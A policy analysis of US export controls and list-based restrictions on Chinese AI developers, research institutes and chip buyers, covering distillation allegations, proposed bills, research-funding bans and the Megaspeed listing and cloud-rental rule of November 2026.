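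Cloud services are the biggest gap. Chinese developers have rented American computing power through intermediaries, trained models in South-East Asian data centres and physically carried training data abroad, and Just Security accepts that an Entity List entry alone cannot cover any of this. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power covers some of it, for both listed and unlisted Chinese companies. That rule may hurt developers more than a listing would. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late, and a source said the rule could delay it into 2027. But the model was due in November, the month the rule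 took effect, so it may already have been behind schedule.

The Entity List does not stop anyone from buying shares in the companies it names. A separate Treasury list limits American investment in certain companies tied to China's military or surveillance industries. Zhipu raised money by listing its shares in Hong Kong while on the Entity List, but this does not show whether investors paid less for the shares because of the designation.

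The damage a listing does to a developer's reputation is hard to separate from general suspicion of Chinese AI. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, an American coding tool owned by SpaceX, told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Yet Cursor had built its own model on one from Moonshot, which is not on the Entity List. DeepSeek is not on the list either, but a federal order already excludes its technology from civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other customers seem untroubled. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, nearly tripled between January and August 2026, to almost 60 per cent.

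A listing could also make a developer harder to restrict later by pushing it toward Chinese hardware. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that developers already used to Chinese hardware will have a head start as American controls tighten. Zhipu, which is on the list, is one of them. But DeepSeek has also been working with Huawei without being listed, so the general chip controls probably explain much of the shift.

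### Why a listing cannot recall an open-weight model

The Entity List restricts what others can supply to a listed company, not what they can import from it, so it does not stop anyone from downloading a model whose parameters Zhipu has published. A user can then run the model on their own computers without dealing with Zhipu again, train it further, rename it and build it into another product.

The two House committees contrast AI models with Huawei's telephone network equipment, which Congress paid US$5 billion to remove from American networks. Officials could find that equipment, but developers may not disclose which AI model theirs is derived from, and replacing a derived model can take months of work. The committees also estimate that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

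Hackers can keep using copies of a listed company's models. World Journal reports that US officials suspect attackers used a tool called Artex to break into an unclassified network that serves the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and that the FBI has named Zhipu's models among several that Artex uses. If BIS imposed harsher terms on Zhipu, the copies already in use would still work.

A listing can only affect a developer's next model, by making it later, weaker or more expensive to train. Officials who want to prevent a dangerous open-weight release therefore can't wait for tests to show what the model can do. They have to list the developer before it has the capability, when there is the least evidence against it.

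### The case for naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

The strongest campaign to list more developers concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

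| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods and timing; account data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, computer vision | Account data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
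| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools | Account data and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent, but volume is only a rough guide to harm. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that reasoning may be worth more to a developer than a much larger number of ordinary replies.

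The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, responded with a proposal. Its paper *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the End-User Review Committee consider adding companies to the Entity List if they distil American models without permission. In IAPS's view, the companies presumably knew that they were breaking Anthropic's terms of service, and went ahead because what they gained was worth far more than the accounts they might lose. Anthropic can close accounts, but the middlemen who resell access open new ones. IAPS argues that only a government can impose a heavy penalty on the practice.

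Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, published a more detailed plan in March 2026, with three phases:

1. BIS lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with a presumption of denial, but leaves room for them to take part in talks on AI safety.
2. The President declares an emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. American cloud companies may no longer sell the three developers computing power for training, and the government may freeze the assets of the individuals and account resellers involved.
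3. If the developers still do not stop, the government freezes their own assets and threatens foreign cloud companies that serve them.

At each step, officials would state what the developers must do for the pressure to be eased, such as verifiably ending the campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts. The plan's main advantage is that it gives a developer a reason to change. The Zhipu listing did not, because BIS never explained what the company should stop doing.

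However, the Entity List is poorly suited to promises of removal, because a single department's objection could keep a developer listed after it had met every condition. Developers would have little reason to believe such promises unless the government settled its terms for removal before listing them.

Zhipu's conduct also suggests that a company already on the Entity List has little more to fear from it. According to VOA, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu. If so, nearly two years on the list did not deter Zhipu. This is not a fair test of whether listing a company for distillation would deter it, since BIS listed Zhipu for something else and never offered to remove it if it stopped distilling Claude.

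### Objections to listing developers for distillation

The evidence comes largely from the accused companies' competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would benefit if the US government restricted Chinese rivals, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind their figures. But only the company that runs a model can see who is using it, so officials could hardly build a case without its help. Anthropic also says that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems.

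The government has since made its own accusations. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. In September federal agencies accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu, of stealing from American AI companies on an "industrial scale". These accusations would be more credible if officials explained how far they had independently checked the companies' evidence. Anthropic's description of payment records and staff profiles probably already meets the Entity List's low standard of "specific and articulable facts", at least for identifying who was responsible.

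It is harder to show how much the distillation helped. IAPS acknowledges that one model's outputs can interact unpredictably with another model's earlier training and do not always improve that model. The Just Security article that proposed the three phases concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own experiments, distillation could bring significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. That makes a benefit plausible, but does not show how much of any particular Chinese model came from Claude. Chan thinks blocking distillation will mostly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power will affect the long training runs behind each new generation.

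Some critics also see hypocrisy, because American developers trained their own models on internet material, often without the owners' permission. This weakens the claim that distillation is theft. It matters less for a listing, which depends on harm to US national security, not ownership. But allies will be less willing to respect the list if it seems to protect American companies' profits.

A list naming only the three developers Anthropic identified in February (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) would also have missed much of the activity by the summer. In the months after its February announcement, Anthropic found seven Chinese companies distilling Claude. The largest campaign by far was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about nine times as many as Anthropic had attributed to the three developers together in February.

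Capabilities can spread further without new distillation. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, that other Chinese laboratories pick up extracted capabilities from published techniques and open-weight models. A laboratory can therefore benefit without ever opening a false account. Naming the resellers might do more than naming additional developers, since several developers use the same ones. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

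American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers and services that host AI models would have to screen customers for links to the listed developers and their affiliates. Asset freezes would also affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Moonshot's. Just Security argues that these burdens are manageable if officials allow time to wind down contracts and issue general permissions for harmless dealings. This argument is more convincing for the Entity List than for asset freezes.

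### Different criteria lead to different names

Officials who want to list more developers must first decide what the list is for. If the criterion is the scale of distillation, Alibaba should come before DeepSeek. If it is capability in cyber operations, the best candidate in autumn 2026 was Zhipu, which was already listed.

If the criterion is military ties, the case against DeepSeek is stronger than its small number of exchanges with Claude suggests. US officials have alleged that it willingly supports China's military and intelligence services, and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on its models. The contracts alone don't show that DeepSeek took part, because contractors can download its open-weight models without its involvement. The officials' allegation is more serious, but they would need to show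 what DeepSeek did. US officials have reportedly decided to list the company but have not published the decision.

A government could also name every leading Chinese developer. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and found concrete security threats from their systems. But if officials would name all seven because they are Chinese and capable, a class rule would cover those seven and any other developer that fits the same description.

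Naming an individual developer makes most sense when it has done something that its competitors have not, and that it could stop doing. Distillation fit that description better in February 2026, when Anthropic had accused three companies of it, than in September.

### Two proposed lists in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public register, the AI Model Extraction Attackers List. According to Just Security, the executive branch would first have to determine, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which organisations had extracted capabilities from leading American models and which had supplied those organisations with fraudulent accounts. It would also examine their methods and any help from foreign governments. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

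The government would then publish the names. The End-User Review Committee would decide by majority vote whether to add these organisations, and certain companies they own, to the Entity List. The President could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a President who may impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if a developer changes its behaviour.

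The public assessment may be the most useful part of the bill, because officials would have to investigate how much distillation contributes to particular Chinese models, which nobody outside the companies knows. But the bill has weaknesses in its definition of the offence and its evidence requirements. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) reported in Taiwan that critics think the definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for every accusation, so that the list does not simply repeat what AI companies have disclosed.

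Both changes seem worth making. If the definition is based on terms of service, a company could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting them. Anthropic's February post shows that a summary of evidence can be useful without revealing every detection method.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, proposes a different kind of list, which would apply to what federal agencies buy and use.

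| | AI Model Extraction Attackers List | No Adversarial AI Act list |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what it names | Organisations that extract capabilities from American models | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Kind of criterion | Past conduct | Origin and control |
| Main consequence | Publicity, with possible export limits and asset freezes | Federal agencies may not buy or use the AI, with narrow exceptions such as research |
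| Main weakness | Officials must prove who did what | It also covers developers that have done nothing wrong |

The purchasing list is better suited to open-weight models because it restricts the user instead of the developer. The US government can control what its own agencies run, even when it has no influence over the developer. A model's origin is also easier to prove than distillation. But officials would still have to decide what counts as Chinese AI. A strict definition would cover Cursor's coding model, which has an American owner and American training on top of a Chinese base model. If the definition were too loose, a supplier could avoid the restriction by renaming a Chinese model. Private companies could still use any model.

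Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the model-theft bill in April without opposition, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence act. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to add three other China bills to the defence act, all about chips or chip-making equipment. The final text was not yet public, so a late addition was still possible.

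The No Adversarial AI Act had made no more visible progress. In November, the two House committees were still calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, which would have been unnecessary if the act had passed. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

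## When to name research institutes and universities

Like Zhipu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence builds large AI models, but it is a non-profit research institute that says it publishes its results. BIS put it on the Entity List in March 2025, two months after Zhipu. Both face a presumption of denial, but the academy's terms are harsher because only its entry carries footnote 4, the clause on foreign-made goods.

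BIS accused the academy of military work on AI models and chips, and of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It made the same accusations, in the same words, against Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company whose listed address is on the same floor of the same building. BIS does not distinguish between the two in its notice, so a reader cannot tell whether the academy designed any chips or only the company did.

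Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the academy called its listing a mistake that had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". The academy says it has released about 200 models, which users have downloaded nearly 600 million times. These releases don't refute the charge, since an institute that publishes most of its work can still keep a military contract secret, but they make it harder to assess. An army could have downloaded the academy's models, like DeepSeek's, without the developer's help, so officials would need to show a contract, military funding or a model adapted for a military user. BIS mentioned none of these.

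Little public evidence has emerged since then to settle the matter. The July 2026 update to the Pentagon's separate list of foreign research institutions omits the academy but includes the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The two lists have different purposes, so the omission does not clear the academy.

### Why a campus is harder to judge than a company

A large university may run a weapons laboratory, a medical school and a history department under one name. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reported that a national laboratory inside Shanghai Jiao Tong University's materials school had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. The laboratory also had research ties with American universities and companies. At least five of the university's schools hold licences that recognise "military quality" work, so its military ties go beyond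 one laboratory, but those ties are weak evidence about what its economists work on.

Links between universities and companies can also mislead. In July 2025, Fudan University signed a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company that BIS listed two months later for supplying China's armed forces. The agreement shows the university was willing to work with a military supplier, but not what it did for the company. Kharon also reports that Fudan's microelectronics school names military-civil fusion as a guiding goal, which is better evidence.

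Universities publish much of their research, so officials can read it and often see who paid for it, which they can rarely do with a company's work. But an army can read the papers too, so a paper with military uses is weak evidence that its authors work for the military. An army that takes part in joint research also gains trained people, practice with equipment and knowledge of which experiments failed, which it cannot get from the published paper.

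Scientists also move between institutions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reports that China's military sent more than 2,500 of its scientists to train and work at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, and that some of them hid their military posts. A list of institutions will miss a scientist who gives a false employer. It may also cast suspicion on someone who studied at a listed university years ago and has had no ties to it since.

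### What export law permits and funders forbid

Export law does not restrict publishable research, so an American professor can write a paper with a colleague at the Beijing academy. The professor needs a licence, however, to send that colleague a controlled chip or unpublished technical data that the rules cover. Governments also make separate lists for research, which restrict public money instead of goods and so can stop the joint paper.

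Canada started refusing some grants on this basis in May 2024, under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023). The Pentagon's list is named after section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, and the current version is the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. ASPI rates Chinese institutions in an online tracker and explains its method in *The 2025 expansion* (2025).

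| | Canada's Named Research Organizations | Pentagon's section 1286 list | ASPI's university tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Connection to military, defence or state security bodies that could put Canada's security at risk | Confirmed activity that makes misuse of US-funded research more likely | Military or security links, or known connections to espionage or human rights abuses |
| Number of names | 103 in August 2024 | 130 in July 2026 | About 210 in late 2026 |
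| What naming triggers | No federal grant to advance a sensitive technology if a team member has a current tie to a listed body | No Pentagon money for fundamental research with a listed body or its employees, or with its equipment | Nothing automatic; most entries carry a risk rating from low to very high |
| How a name comes off | Regular review, with no stated procedure for removal | Update at least once a year, with no stated way to apply | ASPI revises its entries; no formal appeal |

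A researcher can lose a grant because of the first two lists, yet neither government tells a named institute how to get off its list. The Entity List at least has a removal procedure, though a single department can block a removal.

### How the three lists work in practice

Canada's policy has the narrowest effects of the three. It affects a grant application only if the project would advance a listed technology and someone on the team currently works for, or receives support from, a listed organisation. AI is a listed technology, but a social scientist who merely uses AI to sort data is not affected. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* adds that a researcher may keep working with someone at a listed university on other projects, as long as that person takes no part in the sensitive one. Past jobs and degrees do not count, and the list is not meant to guide student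 admissions.

Officials chose the names using a set of indicators, most of them secret. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) gives only one example, an institution's public statement that it does research at the request of a foreign military or security body. The department withheld the rest so that adversaries would not learn how to avoid the list. This worry is reasonable, but an institute that wants to cut its military ties does not know which ones matter. In July 2025 NSIRA, Canada's intelligence watchdog, opened an inquiry into the policy, which it announced in *Review of Select Government of Canada Research Security Measures* (2025). NSIRA can see most of the classified evidence, so it could test the choice of names in ways that outsiders can't.

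Of Canada's 103 names, 33 were also on the Entity List and 16 on the Pentagon's research list. The overlap is small partly because the Pentagon's list was shorter then, and partly because the lists have different purposes. For example, Canada left out the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which is under US restrictions, because health regulators already control work with such laboratories. The count of 103 is also slightly inflated, because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists at least four bodies both as separate entries and as aliases of China's nuclear weapons academy.

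The Pentagon's list has expanded to include civilian universities, which Canada's has so far mostly avoided naming. It began with institutions close to China's defence industry and a few military academies, then added dozens more academies and defence laboratories. Kharon reports that it first named civilian universities in 2025. On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon added more than 25 institutions, including Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, according to the University of Illinois. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that Washington usually starts with targets it can easily justify, sees how courts and industry react, and then adds more.

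The consequences of being listed have widened too. CITI Program (2026), a research-training provider, reports that on 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with listed institutions and certain other Chinese-linked bodies, and report back by the end of the month. Two weeks is very little time to trace every informal collaboration at a large university.

ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* had 186 entries in July 2026, and ASPI added 24 more in September. ASPI insists that the tracker is not a blacklist, and its risk ratings support that claim. A small college planning a summer language course can reasonably accept a partner that an engineering school should avoid, and graded ratings help both decide. But ASPI also suggests that governments use the ratings to shape export controls, so a private judgement can have official effects. According to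 ASPI's *Help & Support* page, most of the evidence is now behind a paywall, and only three institutions are free to view. A university that disputes its rating can write to ASPI, but outsiders without a subscription cannot easily judge who is right.

### Naming one laboratory or the whole university

The Pentagon's list includes one defence laboratory each at Shenzhen University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Central South University, but not the universities themselves. At Tsinghua University, it includes only a centre for security and strategy. But it lists Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong as whole universities, so the funding ban covers mathematicians there as well as missile engineers.

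When military work stays in one laboratory, naming that laboratory fits the evidence better than naming the whole university, but the listing is easier to evade. The parent university can order equipment and pass it on, or a scientist can sign a paper under a different department's name. Laboratories also change names, and the Pentagon's entry for one at the North University of China lists eight other names. Both problems make a laboratory listing hard for an exporter to apply, since a parcel addressed to the university could end up in any building.

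Naming a whole university seems justified when the military runs it, as with China's National University of Defense Technology, or when many of its departments do defence work. Shanghai Jiao Tong may meet the second test if Kharon's account of the five licensed schools is right. The public case for naming all of Fudan looks weaker, because Kharon's evidence is mostly about chips. Officials may know more, but then they could at least say in the notice which departments worry them.

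Large research academies cause the most confusion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has more than 140 institutes, whose work ranges from genomics to satellites. Canada names individual institutes, including the Institute of Computing Technology. The Pentagon's entry covers the academy "and select affiliates", followed by ten names. It is unclear whether a researcher at one of the other 130 or so institutes counts as an employee of the academy. An American university could lose its funding if it guesses wrong, so many administrators will probably treat the whole academy as off limits.

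### When other funders borrow the lists

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, used to judge risky collaborations case by case. In July 2026 it announced a full ban, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. Under the plan, NSF money may not support research with organisations on existing government lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its money. NSF planned to start the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026).

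The borrowed lists include the Entity List, the 1260H list and the section 1286 list. UNC Charlotte's *Prohibited Entity Lists*, a guide for the university's researchers, covers 13 lists they may need to check, including ones about forced labour and telecoms equipment. Congress and federal departments created these lists to control exports, imports, purchases or investments, and few are based on whether joint research with the organisation is dangerous. For example, the NSF plan would bar anyone using an NSF grant from working with the Beijing academy on any topic, even if they published the work, because the academy is on the Entity List.

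Borrowing a list also lets the department that maintains it widen the borrower's ban. When NSF announced its plan, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong were not on the lists, according to UDN's *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作*. The Pentagon added both two weeks later. An NSF-funded ecologist with a collaborator at Fudan would fall under the planned ban, even though the Pentagon was concerned about the misuse of defence research and NSF had made no finding about Fudan.

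The meaning of "collaboration" was still unsettled in the autumn. The University of Kentucky warned its staff that NSF seemed to favour a broad reading that might include co-authorship. The University of Rochester pointed out that the ban could cover work with former students and colleagues who have moved to listed institutions. Under Canada's more careful approach, a team member who leaves a sensitive project for a listed institution must stop working on it, but can still appear as an author for work done before leaving.

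Two proposals would go further. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a US Senate bill, would bar research with listed bodies under any federal research award. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed forbidding federally funded collaboration with whole countries, including China. This class rule would make the choice of which universities to name largely irrelevant to American grant-holders.

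### How much research a listing stops

Hardly anyone has measured well how listing a university affects its joint research. Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* quotes several scholars at listed Chinese universities, who said that joint work with American institutions had dwindled after the listings and since largely stopped. The newspaper is state-run and did not name the scholars, though what they describe is plausible. UDN reports that eight of nine joint US-Chinese institutes closed after a House committee investigated them. One was a partnership between Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua as a whole was not on the lists, so political pressure can end a partnership without a listing.

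Publication counts are hard to interpret. Among Chinese scientists' papers in leading journals, the share with American partners was already falling before 2018 and has fallen faster since. Over the same years, the US Justice Department investigated academics with Chinese ties, and the pandemic stopped most travel. If we simply compared a university's output before and after its listing, we would wrongly attribute all of these effects to the list.

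A better study would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listed university's joint papers with Americans fall from 400 a year to 240, while those of a similar unlisted university fall from 400 to 320. The listed university lost 160 papers, but it would probably have lost about 80 without the listing, so the listing explains only half of the drop. This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Nervous Americans may also avoid the unlisted university, which would make the estimate too low. But governments list the universities that do the most defence work, and American partners might have left those first anyway, which would make it too high.

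No convincing estimate of this kind seems to exist for AI research, and there is even less evidence about equipment. A listed university may replace an American instrument with a Chinese or European one within months, or it may lose a line of research. The difference would take years to appear in publication counts.

### The security case and the scientific case

Governments have good reason to worry about some of these institutions. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which has ties to the US Air Force, recorded 713 exchanges or contacts between foreign universities and Chinese defence institutes from 2015 to 2025, Greene reports in The Nightly. American institutions accounted for 204 of them. The total includes both brief contacts and long-term cooperation, so it measures exposure rather than harm. But it shows that work with military institutes continued long after the risks were public.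 ASPI has also found that dozens of leading Chinese universities are deepening their research partnerships with state-owned arms makers, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker*.

A published list helps universities because few professors can investigate a foreign laboratory's military contracts. Canadian universities welcomed the clarity of their country's list (University Affairs, *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules*). Without named institutions, each university has to guess which ones to avoid, and cautious universities may refuse everyone from China.

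Broad naming can produce the same result. The lists NSF planned to use cover so many leading Chinese institutions that Science magazine described the policy as a ban on work with nearly all of them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. Researchers can't use lists that broad to identify which partners are dangerous. American scientists also lose access to Chinese work in fields where China leads, and some researchers may leave American science. Canada rejected a ban on whole countries to keep joint projects that benefit both sides, and it ignores past affiliations partly to avoid driving away foreign talent.

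Listing universities also burdens scientists of Chinese descent, who may have family, former teachers or old classmates there. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that 570 of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence recorded by the National Institutes of Health up to November 2024 involved China. Universities and civil rights groups worry that reviews of such allegations unfairly target people of Chinese or Asian origin. The numbers alone don't show whether they do, because China may run most of the influence programmes, and some of these target ethnic Chinese researchers. A rule about current employment is easier to apply fairly than one that lets officials weigh a person's whole history.

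Losing contact could also affect AI safety. Researchers in both countries need to know how the other side tests its models and what failures it has seen, and they are more likely to learn this from an institute that publishes than from a company protecting a product. The Beijing academy is an obvious place to ask because it releases models and holds an annual conference. The Entity List does not forbid that conversation, but a funding ban that counts any joint paper as collaboration would discourage it. Funders could exempt published work on testing and preventing dangerous AI behaviour. They would have to word the exemption carefully, since a paper on how a model's safeguards fail can also help someone break them.

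## Naming chip buyers, data centres and cloud customers

Universities rarely move or change owners, but a company that buys AI chips can be only a few months old. Megaspeed signed a service agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex about two months after its official founding, and later became the largest buyer of Nvidia's processors in South-East Asia. Officials can list such a company only after they notice it. By then it may own thousands of chips and rent them to customers whose names don't appear in shipping records.

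### Where a listing takes effect

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip and a foundry, usually TSMC, makes it. A server builder then installs it in a server, typically with seven other chips. A cloud company buys the server and either runs its own data centre or rents space in someone else's. The cloud company's customers use the chip over the internet and may never learn which data centre it is in.

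The Entity List applies to any delivery to which a listed organisation is a party (Federal Register, 2025), so a listing can stop chips or servers at any step. The company making the delivery has to check the parties' names against the list.

| Step | What the recipient gets | Does listing the recipient matter? | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company to server builder | Chips | Yes | The chip company |
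| Server builder or distributor to cloud company | Servers | Yes | The server builder or distributor |
| Landlord to cloud company | Space, power and cooling | Not under US export law | Nobody, unless the local government asks |
| Cloud company to customer | Use of the chips over the internet | Not clearly | The cloud company, under a class rule of November 2026 |
| Cloud company to a later buyer | Used servers | Yes | The cloud company |

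A seller usually knows its own customer but not that customer's customers. Nvidia can check a server builder's name, find nothing wrong, and never learn that the builder's customer is a front for someone else. Export law holds sellers responsible for what they know, including what they are aware is highly probable, but a seller who asks few questions may not know enough to be held responsible.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that a company renting out computing capacity was not shipping anything to the user, so the export rules, and therefore the list, did not cover rentals.

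### The Megaspeed investigation and listing

Megaspeed's growth depended on a customer, Apex, that paid in advance. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports, citing Singapore company records, that Apex signed its agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and prepaid up to nearly US$474 million in June. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit. Such deposits are normal because young cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

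Within a week of the payment, customs officials in Indonesia and Malaysia recorded Megaspeed's first imports, 60 servers with Nvidia H200 chips and 30 with H800s. Megaspeed eventually bought about US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than a thousand times the cash it held in the year it was founded. It rented much of the computing power to Alibaba, which most companies thought was legal at the time. Alibaba needed a licence to buy the chips but could apparently rent them abroad without one. The investigators instead suspected that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

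The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after it spotted suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list the next month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. For the next 17 months, a distributor or server builder who looked up Megaspeed on the Entity List would still have found no match.

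On 23 November 2026, BIS listed seven firms: three in Singapore (Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex), three under Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International), and Megaspeed (Thailand). Suppliers had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, BIS gave one reason for all seven, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" the diversion of advanced computing goods. BIS did not state that any of them had diverted a chip, or identify the products or the intended recipients.

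Three of the companies have responded. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and says it will "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights. It is already fighting its 1260H listing in court. Megaspeed said before the listing that it had hired an American law firm to check its compliance. MSFusion denied having any shareholding link with Megaspeed and said that nobody outside the company controlled it, Global Times reports, but the Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* describes MSFusion as a Megaspeed subsidiary. Share registers should settle the question of ownership fairly easily, though a company can control another without owning it.

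Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Global Times, objects that Washington now restricts companies for presumed risks instead of proven violations, and that a firm can be listed just for belonging to a particular business network. The Entity List standard does allow a listing for risk alone, and prosecutors may not want to reveal evidence during a criminal investigation. But the seven companies had different roles. Megaspeed bought the chips, Swiftdata owned Megaspeed, and Apex was a customer. A single sentence about diversion does not explain what a customer renting computing power is supposed to have done or might do.

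The records suggest one way the listing could affect Apex directly. Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security, so Apex could presumably have claimed that equipment if Speedmatrix broke its contract, whereas an ordinary cloud customer never receives the hardware. After the listing, Speedmatrix would need a licence to hand over anything the export rules cover. Otherwise the listing may have little direct effect on Apex, because Apex mainly rented chips rather than importing them. The class rule that took effect four days earlier probably affects its business more.

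### From guidance to a class rule on renting

BIS moved in stages towards controlling chip rentals. In October 2023 it required a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025 it warned foreign cloud companies that letting Chinese clients train AI models on US-controlled chips could require a licence if there was a high probability of weapons or military-intelligence use. It added that it might list companies that helped with such training even if they had broken no export rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025).

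On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their existing chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the guidance did not define the term. Apex therefore could not buy chips without a licence, but its rentals remained in doubt.

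The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with rentals directly. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power). These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

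The headquarters test depends on where a company is run, not where it is registered. Apex is a Singapore company and Alibaba's top holding company is in the Cayman Islands, but the rule covers Apex because Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou. The rule also covers some work by middlemen. A data centre needs to consider a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

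A data centre operator may need a licence even if it never imported anything. If it starts renting Chinese companies more than the threshold amount of computing power on chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

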